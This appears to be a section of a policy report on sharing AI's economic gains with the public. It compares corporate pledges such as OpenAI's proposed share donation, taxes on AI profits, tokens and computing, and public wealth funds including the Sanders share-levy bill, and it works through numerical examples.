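OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, the best-known idea in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that gain from AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The paper leaves it to governments and AI companies to decide together where the starting capital would come from.

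Besides the fund, OpenAI's paper includes proposals for taxes on automated work, safety nets that start automatically, and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It committed only to collecting comments, holding discussions in Washington, and offering fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

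### The talks about 1% to 5%

Altman had already raised a more concrete version in private. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that he first suggested a government stake in 2025, and Fortune (2026) found that he had been pitching it to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. According to The Decoder, he negotiated directly with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

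Reports put the possible donation at 1% to 5% of OpenAI's shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says companies would donate the stock, so taxpayers would not have to buy it. How the shares would be held is still undecided. One possibility, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), is to put them in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

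The sums for each citizen would be small at first. Divided equally among about 340 million Americans, 5% of OpenAI at its November valuation is worth $184 a person. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would pay each person about $7 a year. If Anthropic also gave 5%, the capital would rise to about $500 a person and the yearly payment to about $20. Alaska's oil fund, the model for the scheme, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. The AI shares would have to become about fifty times as valuable to match that payment.

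A deal to give the government stakes in AI developers faced two obstacles in the summer. First, Altman wanted all the leading American developers to take part, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no indication that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed. It also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a government stake. The second obstacle was legal authority. The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 with leftover CHIPS Act grant money, so it needed no new appropriation, as a speaker explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. No such law covers AI developers, and Axios reported that a deal with them would likely require an act of Congress.

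The administration was receptive. Trump said in June that the talks should move ahead very soon, and Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock, according to Fortune (2026). The same commentary notes that income from the government's current shareholdings returns to the government with no specific purpose, and that no rule would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI. A donation to the Treasury would therefore differ from a fund that pays citizens.

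In early July, people familiar with the talks still called them "very preliminary". Five months later, no agreement is publicly known, and the latest detailed accounts of the talks date from July.

The offer is also smaller than the tax Altman once proposed. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. Two years of that tax would have transferred about as much of OpenAI as the one-time donation.

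### An allotment of computing

Altman has also suggested giving people computing power instead of money. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of the capacity that runs an advanced AI model. They could use it, sell it, or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

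The allotment is attractive because it would keep pace with AI. If AI systems came to do most valuable work, the right to run them would be worth a great deal, while a fixed cash payment might buy less and less of what mattered. But the price of computing has fallen steeply for decades, so an allotment promised as a fixed quantity would lose value. A fixed percentage of total capacity might hold its value better.

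People who need to pay rent would sell their allotment, so it would become a cash income that rose and fell with the price of computing. That income would be tiny at present. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue corresponds to $40 billion a year. If the company set aside a tenth of the services behind that revenue, the allotment would be worth about 50 cents a year for each person on Earth, or $12 for each American if only Americans shared it. Altman offered the idea as speculation, and OpenAI has not promised an amount or a date.

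### Amodei's request for taxes

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that very capable AI may produce both fast growth and severe inequality, and that the hard part will then be sharing the gains. He wants governments first to measure job losses better, and then to adopt policies that slow them. His examples include tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

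Amodei thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Governments could pay for a universal basic income through "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which give people their own assets to invest. According to Axios, a policy paper from Anthropic supports such accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

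These proposals are not pledges, because Anthropic would pay such a tax only if a legislature passed it. Amodei names no rate, and he makes the largest measures conditional on job losses that may never happen. Still, his essay is evidence against the idea that AI companies offer philanthropy only as a replacement for tax.

### The case for starting with promises

The strongest practical argument for pledges is that they can begin now. Anthropic announced its fund and contributed the shares within the same month. The Sanders bill would take 50% rather than 5%, but it has little chance in the present Congress. Someone who wants the public to benefit from AI shares may therefore reasonably prefer the smaller percentage that has already been contributed.

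Giving shares early also lets the recipients benefit from later growth. If OpenAI had given its 5% at the March valuation, the recipients would have gained almost $20 billion by November. As O'Keefe argued about the Windfall Clause, giving is cheaper for a company when its prospects are uncertain. Shares already transferred are also much harder to take back than a promise about future profits.

Consent is also valuable because a company that has helped to design an arrangement is less likely to fight it in court, lobby for its repeal or move its profits abroad. The company may also share knowledge that legislators lack. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says readers should be suspicious of large technology companies' proposals, but calls OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything public bodies have produced.

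OpenAI's own offer does not support this argument well. The talks have lasted more than a year without any transfer of shares, and the offer probably needs legislation, which pledges are supposed to avoid. The argument works better for gifts to a charity or a company fund, which need only the shareholders' permission.

### Whether a small stake buys protection

Many critics think the companies are giving up little in exchange for political safety. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The technologist Ben Werdmuller argues in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* that the fund fails either way, because the shares will be worth little if the predictions about AI are hype, and 5% will not cover the damage if they are right.

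Such a bargain could suit shareholders. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, they keep $79 of every $100 of profit. If they give away 5% of the shares, they keep about $75, the same as they would at a tax rate of 25%. The donation therefore pays for itself if it prevents a tax rise of more than four percentage points, or if it reduces the chance of a 50% levy by about ten percentage points.

Regulation may matter more to the companies than tax. In July, OpenAI was offering the government a share of the profits from its most powerful models while the White House was deciding when it could release them widely. This conflict of interest matters for safety. Other critics reject the whole approach. Goldman (2026) reports the charge that OpenAI's April paper is a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the offer of a share with "JUST. TAX. THEM."

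The evidence only partly supports this reading. Altman began to pitch a public stake in 2025, before Sanders had a bill, so the offer did not start as a response to the 50% levy. In its paper, OpenAI proposes new taxes on capital and automation as well as the fund. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI. A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it will accept than its policy papers are, although the Brockmans gave their own money.

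OpenAI answers that a shareholding would not replace public authority. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the public and its elected politicians should set the rules for AI, even though companies build the systems. Amodei says that the public is right to worry about AI and rejects the common industry view that the problem is poor marketing. He calls for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If its shares were meant to help it avoid regulation, it would hardly be funding a campaign for it, though a company can welcome safety rules and still prefer to decide for itself how much of its profit to give away.

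## The case for taxing AI profits

In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to tax AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), he told the Senate that Americans could not expect corporations to help them "out of the goodness of their hearts". A tax applies to every company that meets its definition, including those founded later, whereas a pledge binds only the companies that make it and lets each one choose the amount, the recipient and the date. Elected legislators set the tax rate, and voters who dislike it can replace them.

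Broader coverage raises much more revenue. One extra percentage point of tax on the profits of Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft would raise about $5.5 billion, roughly six times what the four would owe under the 2020 windfall schedule. A flat tax also collects the same amount from a given total profit however many companies share it, while the Windfall Clause would collect far less from ten equal companies than from one. If AI companies earned $5.85 trillion in total, a 21% profit tax would raise about $1.2 trillion in either case, provided the companies could not avoid it.

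Governments also have the means to collect a tax. A distributor under the Windfall Clause would have to sue a company that refused to pay, while a tax authority can demand the company's records, impose penalties and seize assets. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that a tax could start sooner than most new AI regulation because companies already know how to file and governments already know how to audit. In the US Senate, most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass a tax, though the president can still veto it.

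The leading AI developers currently pay little tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are highly profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Amazon's effective tax rate was 1.4% and Microsoft's was 2.4%, compared with the statutory rate of 21%.

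Ramzanali also fears that AI could shrink the tax base by shifting income from wages to profits. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, and the law taxes capital more lightly. Budget projections only partly support this fear. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, describes work by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who found that faster growth from AI would reduce projected federal debt in every scenario they studied. The reduction was largest when workers lost their jobs and the savings went to the wealthy. Even so, debt would rise from 101% of GDP to at least 126% over thirty years. Taxing those gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below today's level.

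### What each tax falls on

The proposals differ mainly in their base, the quantity to which the tax rate applies.

| Tax | Base | What a loss-making AI company would owe | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Revenue minus running costs, interest and depreciation | Nothing | Senate proposals to end the immediate deduction of data centre costs |
| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a set return on investment | Nothing | Part of Kelly's bill |
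| Cash-flow tax | Money received minus money spent, including spending on equipment | Nothing, or a refund | Existing immediate deductions resemble one half of it |
| Tax on AI use | Tokens, data or revenue | Tax on every sale | Representative Greg Casar's bill |
| Tax on computing | Chips, computing power or electricity | Tax on its data centres | Representative Andrea Salinas's bill |
| Tax on capital gains or wealth | Owners' gains or total fortunes | Nothing, but its owners might owe a great deal | California's Proposition 40 |

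Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, judge taxes on AI profits largely by whether they fall on economic rent or on the normal return, the minimum return investors need to invest. A tax on the normal return, unlike a tax on rent, makes some worthwhile projects unattractive.

An excess-profits tax is meant to tax only rent by exempting a normal return. Suppose a company has invested $200 billion and the law exempts a 10% return. If the company earns $50 billion in a year, it pays tax on only $30 billion. It is difficult to choose the exempt return, which should be higher for riskier businesses.

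Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax AI companies' excess profits, digital advertising revenue and the use of AI. The money would go into a fund to pay for worker programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. The fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation and repay it over time. In September the bill had no co-sponsors.

The bill Casar introduced in August would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the rate would depend on the unemployment rate, and that the revenue would support jobs in fields such as childcare, housing and research. Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that companies would pay on tokens or AI revenue, whichever was higher, so that they could not avoid the tax by redefining a token. The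 tax would raise money even from unprofitable companies. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, so each percentage point of a revenue tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year.

A tax on use is hard to define well. Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing", but the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that it defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, or roughly 1,700 words of plain text. A 10-megabyte video would count as a thousand units, far more than a short mathematical proof, even if the proof took more computing to produce.

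Many economists also object to taxing AI that businesses use to produce other things. In an example on TaxProf Blog, the efficient policy would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. The government would tax the profits from the campaign instead. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want token taxes to work like value-added tax, which exempts business purchases and falls on the final consumer.

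Taxes on computing are better justified when they pay for a specific harm. Salinas's bill would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and, by her estimate, raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and cleaning up hazardous waste. Faivre and Cen add that such a tax encourages companies to use less power. But Gordon and Patel observe that a tax will not both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce AI use.

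If AI replaces most human work, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, because both reduce what people's money can buy by a fifth. The tax would reach AI fortunes when their owners spent them, but a founder with $20 billion in shares may spend very little. Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes could fail if AI systems or their owners reinvested nearly everything. They would then tax AI capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model, or 11% if that model uses different assumptions about how people value future consumption.

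Some tax specialists would avoid new AI taxes. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, favours a broader shift to taxing consumption, while Gordon and Patel would strengthen taxes on all income from capital. With general taxes, governments don't have to decide what counts as AI. General taxes would also cover the gains of a bank or retailer that uses AI to replace its staff, which a tax on AI developers' profits would miss.

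### How a cash-flow tax resembles a non-voting stake

A cash-flow tax lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money. Suppose the rate is 30% and a profitable company spends $100 million on a data centre. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $30 million, so the company bears $70 million of the cost. If the project later brings in $300 million, the company pays $90 million in tax and keeps $210 million. Both the company and the state have tripled their money, as they would have if the state had bought a 30% non-voting stake in the project.

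| The project brings in | Company's cost | Company's return | State's cost | State's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $70 million | $210 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| $110 million | $70 million | $77 million | $30 million | $33 million |
| Nothing | $70 million | $0 | $30 million | $0 |

In general, if the tax rate is *t* and an investment costs *I* and brings in *R*, the state contributes *tI* and receives *tR*. The company's cost and proceeds shrink by the same proportion, so a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing. In the second row, a company that needs a 10% return still gets 10%. The state also gets 10%, which is no more than it could expect from another investment of equal risk. It gains more than that only from projects that earn rent.

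The second project would be less attractive under an ordinary income tax. If the company could deduct the $100 million only when the revenue arrived, it would bear the whole cost itself and pay $3 million in tax on its $10 million profit. That would leave a return of 7%, and the company might decide not to invest.

American law already lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment immediately, which is one reason companies that are building so much pay low effective tax rates. Senator Mark Warner's bill and a draft by Senator Ron Wyden would end immediate deductions for data centres. Under a cash-flow tax, however, an immediate deduction is the state's contribution to the investment, and the state later receives a share of the revenue in return.

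But companies can often deduct interest as well. Suppose the company borrows the whole $100 million at 10%, and the project brings in $110 million a year later. After deducting $10 million of interest, the company pays tax on $100 million. The state contributed $30 million and gets $30 million back, with no return for the year. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining the two deductions can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. A true cash-flow tax would disallow the interest deduction.

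The equivalence also requires the state to share losses. Alphabet can deduct a failed AI project from its advertising profits, but a start-up without profits has no tax bill to reduce. It can only carry the loss forward, normally without interest. If its $100 million project brings in $300 million, it eventually pays $60 million on the $200 million difference. If the project fails and the company closes, the founders and investors lose the full $100 million and the state loses nothing. The state therefore shares in start-ups' successes without sharing the cost of such failures, which gives established companies an advantage over new ones.

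Refunds would fix this but would be hard to defend in public. At a 30% rate, the refund on a loss the size of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss would be about $3.3 billion.

Changing the rate also breaks the equivalence. If Congress raised the rate to 50% after the company had built its data centre, the state would have paid $30 million of the cost but would take $150 million of the $300 million. A shareholder would have to buy more shares to increase its stake. A new cash-flow tax would have a similar effect on everything companies had already built, since the state would take a larger share of the revenue than it had contributed to the cost. For those investments, the tax would resemble a one-time levy on the owners, much like a tax paid in shares.

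### Profit shifting and the global minimum tax

A national tax may miss profits that a company shifts to other countries, whereas a non-voting shareholder has a claim on the company's profits wherever it earns them. An AI company can assign a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use it. If a sale brings in $100 and costs the company $40, it owes $12.60 at home at a 21% tax rate. If it also pays its subsidiary a $50 fee, its profit at home falls to $10 and its tax there to $2.10. Tax authorities can challenge a fee that an unrelated company would not have paid, but they may have no comparable model to check the price against.

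The main international response is a 15% minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If a multinational pays 5% in one country, the rules are meant to let another country collect the remaining 10%. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* notes that the framework does not specifically address AI.

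Dozens of countries have adopted the minimum tax, but it is now much weaker for American companies. A January 2026 agreement exempts groups headquartered in the United States from the rules that let other countries collect the shortfall, though the low-tax country can still collect it. The United States instead taxes foreign subsidiaries' profits itself, at a rate somewhat below 15%, so shifting profits abroad saves a company some, but not all, of its American tax. Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so other governments cannot rely on the minimum tax for much of the surplus.

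Governments can reduce profit shifting by taxing sales where the customers live, since companies can move a subsidiary or a patent more easily than their customers. Taxes on data centres can lead companies to build elsewhere. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, whom Leddy cites, warn that ending immediate deductions for American data centres could send construction overseas, and they would rather tax the resulting profits.

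### Who bears the tax

When a company pays corporate tax, its shareholders receive less profit, its workers may earn less and its customers may pay more. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that existing corporate taxes fall on shareholders and, to a lesser extent, on workers. Some shareholders are not rich, since pension funds also own shares.

Workers bear part of a profit tax when it reduces investment, because they then have less equipment to work with and produce less. A tax on rent avoids this. A company with little competition that already charges its most profitable price cannot gain by raising that price after the government taxes the profit. A token tax, by contrast, makes each use of AI more expensive, so Gordon and Patel expect its costs to spread to users and across the economy.

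The argument about wages also assumes that machines make workers more productive. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics would undermine this assumption. If machines mainly replace workers, taxing investment in machines need not lower wages. Whether that happens depends on how easily machines can substitute for workers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

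### Companies that gain value before they make profits

Profit taxes have so far missed most of the wealth that AI has created, because companies such as Anthropic have gained value long before earning much profit. Anthropic's shareholders generally owe American tax on their gains only when they sell. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs can usually sell without paying tax on the earlier rise in value.

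The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group cited by Leddy, wants to tax at least some of these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. An annual tax is fairly easy to calculate for shares in a listed company such as Anthropic, but harder for shares in OpenAI, which is not listed. Shareholders might have to sell stock to pay the tax, and could reasonably ask for refunds if the price later collapsed. The tax could also be found unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court left open in 2024 whether Congress may tax unsold gains as income.

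California voters rejected a more direct approach in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). At Anthropic's listing price, the tax on its seven founders' shares would have come to about $7 billion if all seven had owed it.

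California voters rejected the wealth tax. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Voters also passed Proposition 42, a billionaire-backed measure that creates a new obstacle to future wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). Yet the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026). The defeat is therefore poor evidence that voters oppose taxing the rich in general, and nobody can tell how the vote would have gone with more equal spending.

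Opponents also argued that rich people would leave California. That objection has less force against a federal tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

### How the Windfall Clause compares with taxation

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation has two advantages over the Windfall Clause: decisions by democratic institutions are often more legitimate, and states may be better at making companies comply. But they argued that the Clause was more politically feasible than a tax and could benefit people all over the world.

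Their claim about feasibility is weaker than it was in 2020. Members of Congress have since proposed several AI taxes, and Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In an October 2026 poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. None of the federal bills has become law, but the Windfall Clause also has no known signatories.

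O'Keefe and colleagues also warned that a tax would be much harder to pass once a company had earned a windfall and could spend part of it on lobbying. The California campaign supports this warning, since opponents raised $378 million before any AI company had come close to windfall profits. But the warning is as good a reason to pass a tax early as to sign a contract early.

The Clause as written still has the worldwide reach claimed for it, because its distributor could spend the money in any country, while Kelly's and Casar's bills would spend it on American workers. But without signatories, the distributor would have nothing to spend. The shares that OpenAI has discussed donating would also go to a fund for Americans.

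## The case for a public fund that owns shares in AI companies

A tax gives the public part of each year's profit but leaves the shares with their current owners. Advocates of a social wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the public, want the public to own the shares. They reason that if AI shifts income from wages to capital, people who live on their wages will lose out unless they own capital too. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, treat a shift of income to capital as one of several possible changes and call the timing and size of AI's effects highly uncertain. A fund suits that uncertainty fairly well, because it pays out more only if capital earns more.

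### Bruenig's American Solidarity Fund

Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, wrote the best-known American plan in 2018, before the current AI boom. *Social Wealth Fund for America* points out that the top 1% of American families owned more than the bottom 95% combined, while the bottom third owned nothing. Between 2007 and 2016 the average wealth of the top 1% rose by $4.9 million, and the median family's wealth fell by $42,000. Bruenig does not think this concentration is new, since the bottom 40% of families owned 0.3% of the country's wealth in 1962.

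Under his plan, the federal government would create an American Solidarity Fund and give every adult one share in it. The government would then gradually acquire stocks, bonds and real estate for the fund, which would pay each adult an equal annual dividend from its investment income. According to the People's Policy Project, nobody could sell their share. Without that rule, people short of money might sell to richer people, concentrating ownership again, as happened with the privatisation vouchers Russia gave its citizens in 1992.

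Democracy Collaborative's *Social Wealth Funds* lists many ways the government could pay for the assets: levies paid in shares by large profitable companies, taxes on wealth and inheritance, rent from public property, taxes on carbon or financial transactions, and newly created money. In These Times reports that the eventual dividend would be several thousand dollars. To pay $3,000 a year to each of about 267 million adults from a 4% return, the fund would need about $20 trillion, roughly a tenth of what American households own.

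Bruenig expects the fund to reduce inequality of both wealth and income. Phenomenal World's *Wealth Begets Wealth* quotes him explaining that wealth would move from the rich into a collective fund, and that the income from it would be divided equally. He also wants the fund to act as an owner. Jacobin's *Why We Need a Social Wealth Fund* (2018) gives the example of using the fund's shareholdings to reduce carbon emissions. Meade, by contrast, wanted the state to receive the income and leave management to others.

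If the public owns a fraction *s* of all capital through a fund, it gets back a fraction *s* of any income that moves from wages to capital. Suppose a country's income is $100, of which workers earn $60 and owners of capital receive $40. A public fund owns a quarter of all capital and pays out $10, so people with no other investments receive $70. If AI then shifts $20 from wages to capital, wages fall to $40, the fund's payments rise to $15, and the total falls to $55. The fund has replaced $5 of the $20 that workers lost.

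Growth would help much more. If national income doubled to $200 and wages were still only 40% of it, workers would earn $80 and receive $30 from the fund, for a total of $110, well above the original $70.

This protection depends on the fund owning many kinds of capital. A fund that held only AI developers' shares would miss the gains of other businesses that used AI, as would a tax on those developers alone. Bruenig's fund would receive part of those gains because it would own assets across the economy.

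Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, argues that AI calls for no new ideas about distribution and that "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches" will be enough. He accepts that AI's direct effects, for example on education, may need specific solutions that nobody can work out in advance. But he thinks governments already know how to share income and wealth, whatever technology has concentrated them. He was responding to a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54% of Americans wanted governments to deal with AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs and only 17% preferred direct income support. The low support for direct payments is a problem for a fund that would mainly provide them.

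### Whether the public is owed a share of AI

Bruenig's argument would apply equally to oil companies or supermarkets, but Sanders makes a special claim about AI. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) summarises his three reasons for the plan: AI companies trained their models on everyone's work, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the public would receive the income. Only the first is about what the public is owed. Other advocates add that the public paid for the underlying research and bears the risks.

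"AI is built on the foundation of human knowledge," Sanders told reporters in a call described by Fortune (2026). The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed the share levy before Sanders adopted it, argue more fully in *Sharing the Algorithm* that AI developers took copyrighted works and also things that belong to nobody in particular, such as people's conversations, faces and voices. They expect licensing schemes to bring creators only token sums, so they would compensate society as a whole with shares. They cite a small precedent from 2025, when an American judge approved a settlement that gave people harmed by the facial recognition company Clearview a 23% stake in it.

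One serious objection is that the levy would pay the wrong people and charge some of the wrong companies. AI developers collected text and images from all over the world, but an American fund would pay only Americans, including those who had never published anything. The bill would also take half the stock of chipmakers that have never trained a large model. RadicalxChange (2026) describes an alternative in which contributors would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. That fits the argument better, but it would require measuring billions of tiny contributions. Some copyright owners can also get paid directly. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

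The debt is also hard to measure. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, say the models would be worthless without the public's data. But the models would also be worthless without chips, electricity or engineers. If every indispensable contributor could claim the companies' full value on these grounds, the claims would total several times that value.

Critics also reject the bill's description of AI as a "public resource". Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who notes that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owned the world's books and conversations in that sense. Supporters therefore cannot rely on an existing property right and need a moral argument for a public claim.

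The second argument is that taxpayers financed much of the early research on neural networks, the computer network that became the internet, and the universities where many AI researchers trained. A private investor who put up money that early would have received shares. But governments financed this work for anyone to use and did not ask for shares. Phone makers, drug companies and online shops have benefited in the same way. Private companies have also paid for most of the recent expansion. The Congressional Research Service estimates that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The argument from public research therefore supports a broad fund like Bruenig's, or ownership conditions on future grants, better than it supports a levy on AI companies alone.

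The argument from risk, which does not depend on the past, is that people who bear AI's risks involuntarily should get some return. Investors expect a higher return for taking more risk, so it seems unfair for these people to get nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that if a few owners received all the gains, humanity at large would still have borne the risks along the way. A shareholder can lose only the money invested, while a worker whose occupation disappears, or somebody harmed by an AI-assisted attack, may lose much more without having agreed to the risk.

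But an equal dividend pays people the same amount whether or not AI has harmed them, so a translator who has lost her income would receive as much as a nurse whose job is secure. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, says in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that government ownership of shares would not necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. A liability rule or a tax on a specific harm would charge a company more when it did more damage. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* favours taxing energy for this reason. The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, accepts that taking half the stock would do something about inequality, but he lists other fears on the left, including job losses, the loss of people's ability to think for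 themselves, and superintelligence.

None of these arguments establishes what percentage of the shares the fund should own. Altman and Sanders have both said that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective experience and knowledge, but Altman offers about 5% of the shares and Sanders asks for 50%. Bruenig's approach avoids this problem because it aims to spread ownership more evenly. The right size for the fund then depends on how evenly the public wants to spread ownership, and nobody has to calculate what AI companies owe for their training data.

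### How the Sanders bill would take the shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) is written as a tax bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a tax paid in shares to one paid in cash, partly because it reaches unprofitable companies and profits earned abroad. Taxes in kind have a precedent in a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay.

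The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including from AI data centres, the chips and network equipment inside them, advanced robotics and AI services. The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year. The tax would probably reach beyond the largest AI companies, which Sanders describes as the bill's target. OpenAI, for comparison, takes in $200 million about every two days, and the definition would probably also cover many makers of industrial robots and data centre equipment that few people think of as AI giants.

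A company with other businesses would first have to split itself up. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, its AI business would have to stop sharing directors or officers with any non-AI company, lending to one, owning shares in one or belonging to one. The public would then receive half of the AI business and no share of the rest. Google would have to separate its AI models from the search engine that uses them. Read strictly, the rule would also make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is extremely short for such a split. The telephone company AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in January 1982.

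The company would then issue the Treasury as many new shares as already existed. If there were 100 shares before, there would be 200 afterwards, and someone who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, emphasises that companies could not hand over existing shares instead. The Treasury would receive as many shares of each class as already existed, including any founders' shares with ten votes each, so the public would end up with half the shareholder votes as well as half the dividends.

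Companies would have to give the fund a free share for every share they issued after the levy, including shares for employees, even though Sanders calls it a one-time tax. This would make it costly to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the levy, half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders, and it sells $20 billion of new stock. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half is worth $110 billion. The new investors own $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion, so they have lost $10 billion to the fund. A company could avoid this by borrowing, because the bill's definition of equity does not cover ordinary debt.

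The bill would calculate the penalty for underpayment as though the rate were 60%, and charge $1 million for failing to file a return. A company that moved abroad would often still count as American if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

### Who would hold the votes

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from lists of candidates, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair and the experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss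 them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Commissioners could not have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment, and could not work for one for five years afterwards. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. But the bill does not stagger commissioners' terms, so a single president would nominate the entire first commission.

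The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. It would have to publish its votes at least every three months. Half the votes are enough to block a shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but not enough to pass one alone.

The bill sets five goals for the commission and the fund's directors: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and other shareholders could not sue them for it. To keep the fund from turning rivals into a cartel, the bill forbids the commission from coordinating the conduct of competing companies.

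### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

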